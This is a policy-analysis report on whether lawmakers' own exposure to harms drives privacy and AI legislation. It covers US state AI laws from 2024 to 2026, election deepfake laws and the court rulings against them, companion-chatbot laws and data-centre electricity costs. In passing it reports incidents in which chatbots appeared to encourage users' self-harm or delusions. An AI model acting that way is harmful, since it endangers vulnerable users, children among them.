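Lawmakers may protect everyone when the harm could happen to anyone, but this would explain only some of the laws. It fits the video and phone records cases, since Bork rented videos as a private customer, whereas the senators' phone records were obtained because of events they were involved in as senators. It doesn't fit the home address cases. Data brokers sell nearly everyone's home address, and both stalkers and assassins use them, yet the Anderl Act and S. 2144 cover only people in or close to government.

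Opposition explains more of the pattern. The video act imposed modest duties on shops that mostly supported it, so its sponsors lost few votes by extending it to every customer. A ban on selling anyone's address would threaten the data brokers' whole business and raise harder questions about free speech and public records. Limiting the ban to a few thousand people reduces most of those problems. Cruz gave direct evidence of this in his second objection to Wyden, when he defended the narrow bill by saying that a wider one would not survive.

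The route a bill takes probably matters too. The video act had its own hearing, where its sponsors had to explain whom it was for. The Anderl Act and the phone-records provision became law as parts of large bills that Congress was determined to pass for other reasons. A narrow clause is easy to add to such a bill, but a general privacy law is large enough to endanger the bill's passage. However, the choice of route may be another effect of opposition, because sponsors choose it partly based on who will oppose them.

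Public embarrassment limits what officials can take for themselves. Senators passed a bill on their own physical safety without a recorded vote, but the House united against letting them collect half-million-dollar payments. Fear of embarrassment could also lead politicians to write a deepfake law that covers everyone, even if they mainly wanted to protect themselves.

### The cases that left no law behind

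The Bork story has encouraged people to see a general rule. Reason's *Public Officials Become Protective of Privacy When Under Scrutiny* cites the video act as an example of how officials' discovery that bad privacy policies can hurt them too "tends to produce an immediate, electric effect on policy". But the case is weak evidence for a rule, because people remember it for having led to a law. They soon forget officials whose humiliation changed nothing, as well as laws prompted by harm to people who weren't well known.

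This can mislead badly. Suppose that 200 serious breaches of privacy occur over several decades, and 40 of them affect officials.

| | New law | No new law | Share that led to a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 breaches that affected officials | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| 160 breaches that affected only other people | 16 | 144 | 10% |

In this example, officials' exposure to a harm makes no difference to whether a law passes. Someone who collects only cases in which a politician was embarrassed and a law followed will still find four good ones, and can't tell from them that exposure had no effect. Real cases exist for the other combinations of exposure and legislation. The Senate committee listed 11 earlier privacy statutes and did not trace any of them to a harm that a legislator had suffered.

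No new law followed the breach of DC Health Link, the Washington, DC, health insurance marketplace where many members of Congress and their staff buy their coverage. In March 2023 its managers learned that hackers had taken customers' data from a badly configured server. The breach affected 56,415 people, according to *Ranking Member Connolly's Opening Statement at Joint Subcommittee Hearing*. They included 17 members of Congress and 43 of their relatives, as well as 585 House staff and 231 of their relatives.

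Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 19 April, about six weeks after the breach was discovered. Roll Call's *Lawmakers scratching their heads at lack of answers on health breach* (2023) quotes Representative Barry Loudermilk as saying the breach had left the congressional community "in shock". But the House Oversight Committee's summary, *D.C. Health Exchange Head Struggles to Explain Huge Data Breach*, describes a discussion of what went wrong at the exchange, how to help those affected and how well the House protected its own data.

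No general federal privacy law followed. More than three years later, in June 2026, a House panel was still debating a Republican draft. Supporters called it a sensible extension of the nearly two dozen state privacy laws, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September.

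This is good evidence that exposure does not reliably produce a general law, but weaker evidence on whether exposure has any effect. The 17 members were only about 3% of Congress. A privacy law that governs how companies collect and share data might not have prevented a mistake in setting up a server, so the victims had no obvious reason to see one as the remedy. The breach also had not killed anyone or embarrassed a particular politician. But it was not the first breach to affect a member. Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, told the hearing that he was among the nearly 22 million people whose information was exposed in a 2015 breach of federal personnel records.

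Threats to state legislators are harder to reconcile with the prediction, because more officials are exposed and the remedies can be simpler. Panetta describes a survey of more than 300 women legislators in which 93% had experienced some form of harm or abuse in office. Yet 53% named a lack of training in handling threats as one of the main failings in their security, and 46% named the lack of a panic button for reporting incidents. A legislature could provide both without regulating any industry or restricting anyone's speech. However, women hold only about a third of the seats, and the men who hold the rest may face less abuse or take it less seriously.

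## What US state AI laws cover, 2024 to 2026

Laws on privacy and security show what can follow when officials suffer a harm, but the prediction is about AI. Premise 4 is that AI laws concentrate on deepfakes of politicians. State laws are the best test of this, because Congress has passed very few AI laws, while state legislatures passed 144 in 2025 alone. Deepfakes are the most common subject of these state laws, but most deepfake laws deal with sexual images. In 2026 legislators also turned to chatbots that may harm children and data centres that may raise electricity bills.

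### Deepfakes in the 2025 counts

The most detailed figures come from MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for its clients. It counted 634 AI bills and 99 laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. The share of bills that became law fell from 15.6% to 11.9%. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 laws from 2025 into four groups.

| What the law does | Laws | Share |
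|---|---|---|
| Restricts making or sharing deepfakes | 67 | 46.5% |
| Places duties on companies that build or use AI | 28 | 19.4% |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 22 | 15.3% |
| Places no duties on anyone, such as a law that sets up a study group | 27 | 18.8% |

The true number of deepfake laws may be slightly higher, because the interim November version of MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes two laws on sexual deepfakes in its group of laws with duties for companies.

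An earlier count from around August 2025, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), found 1,080 AI bills. Governors had signed "less than 11%" of them, or at most 118. The count also gives the number of bills introduced on several subjects, so it can show which kinds of bill pass most easily.

| Subject | Bills | Laws | Passage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
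| Deepfakes | 301 | 68 | 22.6% |
| State government's own use of AI | 64 | 13 | 20.3% |
| Health care | 83 | 9 | 10.8% |
| Everything except deepfakes | 779 | at most 50 | at most 6.4% |

A deepfake bill was therefore at least three and a half times as likely to become law as another AI bill.

The final count of deepfake laws is one lower than the August count, so MultiState must have reclassified some laws in between. Legislators also introduced more bills after August. It would therefore be wrong to mix the two counts, for example by dividing the final 67 laws by the earlier 301 bills.

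The high passage rate fits the prediction, but bills on state government's own use of AI passed almost as often, and they don't protect politicians from anything. Both kinds of bill face weak opposition, for different reasons. CAID calls election deepfake bills "low-friction" because the harm is easy to picture, the target is narrow and the rule is easy to draft. Bills on state government's use of AI are low-friction because few private companies have to comply with them.

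### Sexual or political deepfakes?

In its opening summary, MultiState's August article describes most of the 68 deepfake laws as targeting sexual deepfakes, but its main text puts all 68 in that category.

Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* counts 64 deepfake laws by 10 July, including 42 about sexual deepfakes and 8 about political ones. Most of the others dealt with matters such as the duties of technology companies, fraud or property rights. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, the number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 between January and July 2025, which would have taken at least seven new laws.

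If MultiState's 67 laws divide in the same proportions, about 8 concern political deepfakes. That would be roughly 6% of the AI laws states passed in 2025, which is far too few to support premise 4.

Many states had already passed laws on political deepfakes before the 2024 election and had less need for another, so one year's laws could understate legislators' interest in the subject. But many states also had laws on sexual deepfakes already, 32 of them by January 2025, and that number still rose to 45 by July. A year later, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes and 46 had laws on sexual ones. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reported for Ballotpedia that every state but one had passed at least one deepfake law by the end of July 2026.

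Personal exposure could still have influenced the laws on sexual deepfakes, because politicians and their relatives can be victims too. Whether it did is unclear from the counts, which don't include who sponsored each law or why.

### Why counts of laws mislead

Each law counts as one, so a one-page provision that makes it a crime to share a certain kind of image has the same weight as a comprehensive statute on AI in hiring, lending and housing. MultiState's broad definition of an AI law also includes laws on driverless cars, facial recognition and funding for AI education. One of the 2025 laws, from Utah, mainly extends an existing AI law until July 2027.

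Overweighting is about effort, and a topic's share of legislative effort could differ considerably from its share of laws. If a law that places duties on companies took five times as much legislative work as any other AI law, deepfakes would account for 26% of the work behind the 144 laws (67 ÷ 256), even though they are the subject of 46.5% of them.

A law's reach also matters. An Ohio law that makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes does little for people in Indiana, so every state needs its own version and the number of laws rises towards 50. But if California makes an AI developer publish its safety plans, people in every state can read them. Three states have now passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and those laws may have more effect than three criminal provisions.

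Passage rates understate how often proposals pass in subjects that are popular in New York. Legislators there often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and MultiState counts the two versions as two bills but, if the proposal passes, as one law. If legislators introduced 10 proposals this way and passed 4, MultiState would record 20 bills and 4 laws, a passage rate of 20%, although 40% of the proposals passed.

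Researchers also disagree about which subjects are most common. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) counts only 64 bills on deepfakes and biometrics combined, while MultiState counts 301 on deepfakes alone. The Florida paper probably puts many deepfake bills under other themes, such as child safety (72 bills) or labelling (91). Its largest theme is government's own use and oversight of AI, with 223 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), which uses a list of 1,033 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures, finds more bills on health care than on government use, and just 4.5% on elections.

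Sources disagree most about which bills passed. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, used a list of 260 bills kept by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They found that, as of 27 June 2025, none of the 53 bills on intimate images and child abuse material or the 33 on elections had become law, while 6 of the 13 employment bills had. If this were correct, deepfake bills would be among the least successful AI bills.

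Dawson and colleagues list 86 bills, none of which had passed, but Ballotpedia counted 64 new deepfake laws two weeks later. Dawson and colleagues note that trackers use different criteria. That could explain why their list is shorter, but hardly why it shows no bills as passed. The list was probably incomplete or out of date.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up covering 386 bills up to October 2025, may have the same gap. It found that bills to protect individuals passed least often and bills on "responsible governance" passed most often (44 of 114). The second result is easier to trust because it agrees with the high passage rate that MultiState found for bills on government's own use of AI.

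### The 2026 sessions

States passed slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, according to a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy (Babwah Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

| | AI laws | Data centre laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, to 1 July | 121 | 27 |
| 2025, whole year | 159 | 37 |
| 2026, to 1 July | 109 | 28 |

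Nobody appears to have published a total for 2026 by early December. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, summarises a technology trade association's review that names the main subjects and the most active states but gives no number of laws. By 1 July 2025, states had passed 76% of that year's AI laws. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 143 laws. That estimate may be too high, because some legislatures hold shorter sessions in election years.

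### Laws on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. They were the most active area of state AI law in early 2026, according to Babwah Brennen, who counted more than 100 bills and 14 new laws by July. California and New York had passed the first two companion chatbot laws in 2025. The 14 new laws came from six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control.

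Most of the chatbot laws require companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human and to address certain dangers, including self-harm and sexual content involving minors. California's 2025 law also requires companies to remind children every three hours to take a break. The parties disagree mainly about age checks and parental supervision, and Republican bills are more likely to include strong requirements for them. California's governor vetoed a stricter proposal, listed in Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could rule out certain foreseeable harms.

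The chatbot laws are mainly meant to benefit children, who are neither policymakers nor voters. This counts against any version of the prediction in which legislators act only on harms to themselves. The laws also place duties on technology companies, so legislators faced more opposition than they would over a typical deepfake bill. Fewer than 14% of the chatbot bills had passed by July, well below the rate for deepfake bills in MultiState's 2025 count, although the two trackers aren't strictly comparable.

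But legislators might be trying to protect their own children and grandchildren, as the fathers did in the draft votes. Researchers could test this similarly, by checking whether legislators sponsor fewer chatbot bills once their youngest child turns 18.

For now, public tragedies are a simpler explanation for the early chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) describes these laws as responses to court cases and well-known incidents in which chatbots appeared to encourage self-harm or delusions. These cases had sympathetic victims and a company to blame, much like the events that put other subjects on the agenda.

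For the same reason, chatbot laws are only weak evidence that legislators care about diffuse harms. A child's suicide is a severe loss to one family. If chatbots had only made millions of teenagers slightly lonelier, legislators might not have passed any laws about them.

### Electricity bills and data centres

Data centre costs are closer to a purely diffuse harm. Suppose an electricity company spends $120 million on new power lines for a data centre and recovers the money from 2 million households over ten years. Each household pays 50 cents a month and can't tell from its bill what the money is for.

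Several states have acted to stop this. A 2026 Oklahoma law requires electricity companies to charge very large customers separate rates that cover the cost of serving them, including costs left over if a data centre closes or uses much less power. Alabama introduced a review of large electricity contracts, Idaho limited where data centres can buy water for cooling, and Washington and Maine removed tax breaks. Maine's legislature also passed a pause on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

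States passed 27 data centre laws in the first half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026, but policy partly reversed. Most of the 2025 laws extended tax breaks, whereas many of the 2026 laws gave states more control.

These laws are the best evidence against premise 5, because legislators acted on a small cost spread across many people even while they were passing deepfake laws. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because although legislators pay electricity bills too, 50 cents a month is too little to motivate anyone. The gunfire at Ron Gibson's home shows that data centres can put officials in danger, but one attack on an Indiana councilman doesn't explain laws in Oklahoma or Idaho.

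Voters' anger is a better explanation, and it may depend on unusual features of data centres. People see their electricity bill every month, even if they can't tell what caused an increase. A data centre also has neighbours, and those who dislike it have a strong reason to organise. Dozens of cities have paused data centre construction. Job applicants rejected by hiring software have no building to protest against and no monthly reminder of what they lost.

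Bills addressing other diffuse harms had mixed results. In 2026 states passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska restricted using AI to vary prices. But broad laws against discrimination by AI did badly. Dozens of comprehensive bills failed in 2025, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues. In 2026 Colorado cut back the comprehensive law it had already passed. Legislators seem willing to protect people from a diffuse harm when the rule is narrow and affects a single industry.

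In the states most active in regulating AI, bills on future risks have sometimes become law when bills on diffuse harms have not. The law firm Steptoe tracks selected AI bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. By 3 August 2026, none of the tracked bills on consumer protection, employment or health care had become law. The only ones that had were aimed at AI developers, and they included safety laws in Illinois and New York. California's legislature had not finished its session by then, and another firm would have chosen different bills. Epstein Becker Green (2026), which tracks only consumer transparency, health care and employment, considers health care the most active area of the year.

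### The December 2025 executive order

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge in court state laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The order could not cancel state laws by itself, because preemption generally takes an act of Congress (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

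The order listed some kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including those on child safety and data centre infrastructure. The administration's March 2026 guidelines for federal legislation also supported protecting children and limiting electricity price rises caused by data centres, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. States were most active on these two subjects. Babwah Brennen thinks that the order may have influenced the mix of laws, but that both subjects would have attracted attention without it.

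The timing suggests the order's effect was modest. California and New York passed their chatbot laws before the order, and states had begun to restrict data centres in 2025. Babwah Brennen and colleagues predicted more laws on AI and children in their 2025 report, written when the administration had considered such an order but not issued it. Broad discrimination bills had also been failing for a year, which the researchers partly attribute to the administration's general opposition to diversity policies.

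The number of states that had passed an AI law by 1 July fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. The legislative calendar could account for four of those ten states, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all passed AI laws in 2025 but don't hold regular sessions in even-numbered years. The order could also have deterred some states.

States with more broadband money to lose were not clearly more cautious about passing AI laws, as would be expected if the threat to that money had worked. States that had passed AI laws by July stood to receive $742 million each on average, compared with $921 million for those that had not. But California has since passed several AI laws, and moving it alone into the group with laws reverses the gap, to $874 million against $780 million. There was no clear party pattern either, as 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full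 Democratic control had passed an AI law.

Babwah Brennen and colleagues suggest that the earlier push in Congress to ban enforcement of state AI laws prompted several efforts in Democratic states, including New York's law on frontier models.

### Which harms get the least attention

Sorting laws by subject doesn't show which harms they address, because a law on health care could be about privacy, discrimination or unsafe advice. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, but it covers federal documents, not state laws. It uses 684 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers. An AI model had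 rated how fully each document covered 24 risks from a list developed at MIT. A rating of "good" required specific measures, typically in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
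| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Loss of value of human work and culture | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |
| Harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

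No document mentioned the welfare or rights of AI systems, the last of the 24 risks.

The least covered risks are mostly diffuse or in the future, which fits the prediction that lawmakers neglect such risks. But the most common subjects are security, governance failures and unreliable AI systems, not deepfakes of politicians. Coverage also varies a lot among future risks, and AI with dangerous capabilities appears in more documents than discrimination does, even though discrimination is already happening.

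Hung and colleagues suggest that laws cover risks such as security breaches and loss of privacy because these fit into existing areas of regulation, so officials know how to write rules about them. This explanation doesn't involve politicians' own experiences. Coverage is thinnest where a harm is indirect, builds up slowly or has nobody clearly responsible for it.

The study has important limits as a test of the prediction. Deepfakes aren't a separate category among the 24 risks, so it can't be used to compare political deepfakes with anything else. It counts proposals as well as enacted laws, and it leaves out general laws, such as those on pollution or employment, that may already cover some of the neglected harms. MIT also warns that the AI ratings tend to find coverage where a document only uses the language of governance. MIT's map of about 1,000 AGORA documents shows almost the same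 gaps, but most of those documents are federal too, so it provides little independent confirmation.

No comparable study of state laws appears to exist, and the states may differ from the federal government in which harms they address. For example, only two of the 684 federal documents covered environmental harm well, but Idaho's legislature has restricted data centres' water use.

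## Election deepfake laws

Only about 6% of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 deal with political deepfakes, but these laws are the most direct test of whether self-interest shapes AI regulation. Legislators who restrict fakes of candidates protect themselves whenever they run for office, while rules on hiring software mostly protect other people. If self-interest matters anywhere in AI law, it should affect what these laws contain and who proposes them.

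### How the laws spread

Texas passed the first election deepfake law in June 2019, and California followed in October. No other state passed one until 2023. The counts below use dates from Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which lists individual bills up to 15 June 2026.

| Period | States passing their first law |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 16 |
| 2025 | 7 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 5 |

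The total of 33 includes Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states as of July 2026, and Ballotpedia counted 28, so trackers evidently disagree about which laws qualify.

State legislation on election deepfakes peaked in 2024, the first presidential election year after AI voice and image generators became cheap. Deepfakes of state legislators were probably still rare then, so most sponsors may have feared being deepfaked but had not experienced it.

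Many election deepfake bills failed, which is surprising if legislators badly wanted the protection. The Iowa House passed bills in 2024 and 2026, but neither became law. Governors vetoed bills in Louisiana in 2024 and Virginia in 2025. Louisiana's governor could run for re-election, so the bill he vetoed might have protected him, while Virginia's governor could not run for a second consecutive term.

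### What the laws require

Most states allow deepfakes of candidates as long as they carry a label. According to MultiState, only Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive ones even if they are labeled. Most laws with a time limit apply only in the 90 days before an election.

| State | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Bans deceptive deepfakes | 30 days before an election |
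| Montana | Requires a label | 60 days before voting begins |
| Colorado | Requires a label, plus the AI tool, date and time in the file's metadata | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election |
| California (AB 2839, blocked) | Bans most deceptive content, but allows satire and candidates' fakes of themselves with a label | 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after |
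| Arizona | Lets candidates seek a court declaration that an item is fake, on easier terms than other people | 180 days before an election |

The laws typically exempt news organisations, online platforms and satire that a reasonable viewer would recognise. Some states punish only people who intended to deceive, while others also punish those who should have known that the content was fake.

Who can sue is a clearer sign of whom a law is meant to protect. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Injunctive and civil relief* (2025), a candidate harmed by an illegal deepfake can sue, and so can the candidate's party. If the harm is continuing, the court must give the case priority over all others. The provision does not give voters who believed the fake a right to sue. California's AB 2839, by contrast, let anyone who received the content sue.

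Some of the laws also cover only fakes that hurt a candidate. AB 2839 applied to content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and Montana's law requires labels on negative ads, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). If supporters faked a video of their candidate pulling a child out of a flood, it could mislead voters as badly as any attack ad, but such a law would not cover it.

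This gap is the best evidence of self-protection in the text of the laws. It fits Goldberg's finding that bills focused more on candidates' reputations, while the testimony was mostly about voters. But drafters may instead have copied the approach of defamation law, which also covers only statements that damage somebody.

### Which came first, the fake or the bill?

In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, spread on social media. Somebody had slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words. The video was edited without AI, so it was not strictly a deepfake, but it made the danger of deepfakes easy to imagine.

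The Pelosi video cannot explain why Texas legislators proposed their law, because the deadline for introducing most bills had passed in March, before the video appeared. The video had more time to influence California's law, which the governor signed more than four months after its release. Pelosi sat in Congress, so she could not vote on either state's law. If the state legislators acted out of self-interest, it was because they feared becoming targets themselves.

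In the best-known American case, thousands of voters got a phone call two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 presidential primary in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the imitation. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers need consent before using them in most automated calls.

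The FCC ruled within three weeks, but it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November. Its members are appointed rather than elected. Although a harm to the president led to it, the ruling also covers scam calls to ordinary people.

State legislators had also begun to regulate election deepfakes before the call. Five states already had laws, and legislators in Wisconsin and Ohio had introduced bills in late 2023. Wisconsin's became law in March 2024. The call gave other legislators a vivid example and may have helped their bills pass, but states would probably have passed many of the 16 new laws anyway because of the approaching election.

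California's 2024 laws look more like a personal reaction. On 26 July Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers, Governor Gavin Newsom soon denounced the video on X and endorsed laws against this kind of satire. On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, which required large platforms to take down deepfakes of candidates.

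But legislators had introduced both bills in February, five months before the video, which probably influenced only their wording. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute writes that legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace an exemption for satire in AB 2839 with a labelling requirement. The institute is not neutral, but the final law did require a label on satire. Harris was a fellow Californian and the presidential candidate of Newsom's party, so party loyalty explains his reaction as well as fear for himself does. Kohls and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, also made fake ads of Newsom that year, possibly after he signed the laws.

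In a few cases the sponsors had been targets themselves. The Idaho bill whose cosponsor had faced manipulated media in his last race became law in March 2024. In Texas, Dade Phelan, a former speaker of the state House, sponsored a 2025 bill to require labels on altered political ads, after opponents in his 2024 primary sent out a doctored photo of him hugging Nancy Pelosi. The House passed the bill in April, but it failed in June. These cases support premise 1, that exposure changes what individual policymakers do. Phelan's case also shows that a bill can fail even when its sponsor is a motivated victim and a former speaker.

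Montana's election deepfake law, which State Senator Janet Ellis sponsored in 2025, was in place before a committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out mailers in 2026 attacking state legislators' voting records. The mailers used AI-generated images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins to symbolise bills they had supported, according to *HLLI Sues Montana Over Restrictions on Political Speech Featuring AI-Generated Images* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. Three of his targets filed complaints, according to the Montana television station KTVQ. One told the Daily Montanan, in a quotation carried by the Kiowa County Press, that she complained "because the mailer was false and the sender broke the law".

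Politicians are clearly willing to use these laws. Their use of the laws is weaker evidence of why legislators passed them, because a legislator who voted for a law to protect voters would also use it when targeted by a deepfake.

### Why judges blocked California's laws

Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, and John Mendez, a federal judge in California, suspended most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, about a month before the election. In August 2025, his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* made the block permanent for Kohls and the other plaintiffs.

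Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that California has a compelling interest in protecting them. His objections were to the way the law did it:

- **It chose between viewpoints.** The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but left alone fakes that could help one. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than everybody else. Both features meant that it had to pass strict scrutiny.
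- **California had gentler options.** Politicians can already sue for defamation or breach of privacy, and the state could pay for fact-checking or public education. It had not shown that these would fail.
- **The label would ruin satire.** On many videos the required text would have filled the whole screen, which Mendez thought would "kill the joke".
- **Nobody could tell what was illegal.** A fake of a candidate promising open borders might please the candidate's supporters and offend other voters, so whether it does harm depends on who is watching. California's own lawyer would not take a position on whether the Harris parody broke the law.

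A court struck down the law partly because it protected candidates only from unflattering fakes, the feature that looks most like self-protection.

But Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive in court. One would cover only false claims about matters such as when and where to vote, which would protect voters. Another would allow lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. So if a future law gives rights only to politicians, legislators may have written it that way to satisfy a judge.

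AB 2655 failed for a different reason. The federal law Section 230 largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. The judgment stops California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, the two platforms that sued, and leaves their free speech arguments undecided. California appealed in September 2025, and the platforms filed their answer in March 2026.

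Courts have since struck down or limited other states' laws. In January 2026 a judge struck down Hawaii's law, which covered recklessly distributing deceptive ads that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In September another judge ruled that Montana could not stop Bartel and his committee from using AI-generated ads in that year's election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

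All five states that passed their first law in 2026 did so after the rulings against California and Hawaii, and Maryland chose an outright ban. Legislators may have cared enough about deepfakes to take the legal risk, but that risk was small for them because a sponsor gets credit for passing a law even if a judge later blocks it.

### Congress and the Federal Election Commission

Members of Congress are more prominent targets than state legislators, but they have passed no law on political deepfakes. The law firm alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in political ads in June 2026.

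The proposed Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI-generated media, particularly in political advertising, according to *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI* (Kuckuk, 2025). Here too, the bill came before its sponsor's best-known exposure to deepfakes. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it with support from both parties in September 2023, almost two years before a fake video of her commenting on a jeans advertisement spread online.

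A newer bill from Senator Jeff Merkley aims mainly to protect voters. His office's *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026) presents it as a defence against mass voter suppression. The summary's examples include the Biden call and fake images of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump. A law that covers only attacks on candidates would not cover the Swift images.

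The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write a new rule on deepfakes in September 2024, but said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology the impostor uses. This interpretation does little about the more common case, where a campaign openly pays for an ad that makes its opponent appear to say things they never said.

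Some members of Congress were even prepared to give up the protection states had provided. In May 2025 a House committee took up a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI rules for ten years, and Public Citizen warned that it would undo state laws on campaign deepfakes. The sponsors could have exempted these laws if protecting themselves had been a high priority.

Congress's failure to act on election deepfakes is evidence against the simple claim that politicians regulate whatever affects them. It is weaker evidence than a state legislature's failure would be, because Congress passes few laws on any subject.

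### Have deepfakes damaged elections?

There is little sign that deepfakes have changed a major American election. The R Street Institute found little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared, yet legislators in 25 states were considering new bills in early 2025. The Biden call was a clear attempt to keep people from voting, but Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary as a write-in candidate.

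However, small effects are hard to detect. California's expert witness told the court that political deepfakes can influence how people vote, can lead some people not to vote, and can spread too fast for governments to correct. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, warns that a fake can influence even voters who know it is AI-generated. It can also make them give up trying to work out what is true.

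FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that AI-generated ads can also hurt the candidates who use them, and notes that Andrew Cuomo drew criticism for running such ads against Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race.

The 2026 midterms will provide far more evidence, but the effects of AI-made ads were still unknown in late October, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. States have probably given political deepfakes too much weight relative to the damage so far. Whether it is also too much relative to the expected damage depends on the chance that one convincing fake decides a close race at the last moment.

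### Politicians as users of AI

Politicians make deepfakes as well as being harmed by them, and the prediction accounts only for the harm. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads (Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism organisation Poynter).

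*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, for the period up to 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers. Ads without disclaimers were therefore easier to miss, so the true undisclosed share may be higher.

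These figures are not counts of deepfakes, and an undisclosed ad isn't necessarily illegal. Some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. Others showed opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of Democrat James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico, a state legislator, replied that he had already tried to pass a ban on deepfakes.

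Paxton's ad appeared in Texas, which has the country's oldest election deepfake law. But the law applies only in the last 30 days of a campaign, and in February The Texas Tribune (2026) described AI in political advertising as a "free-for-all."

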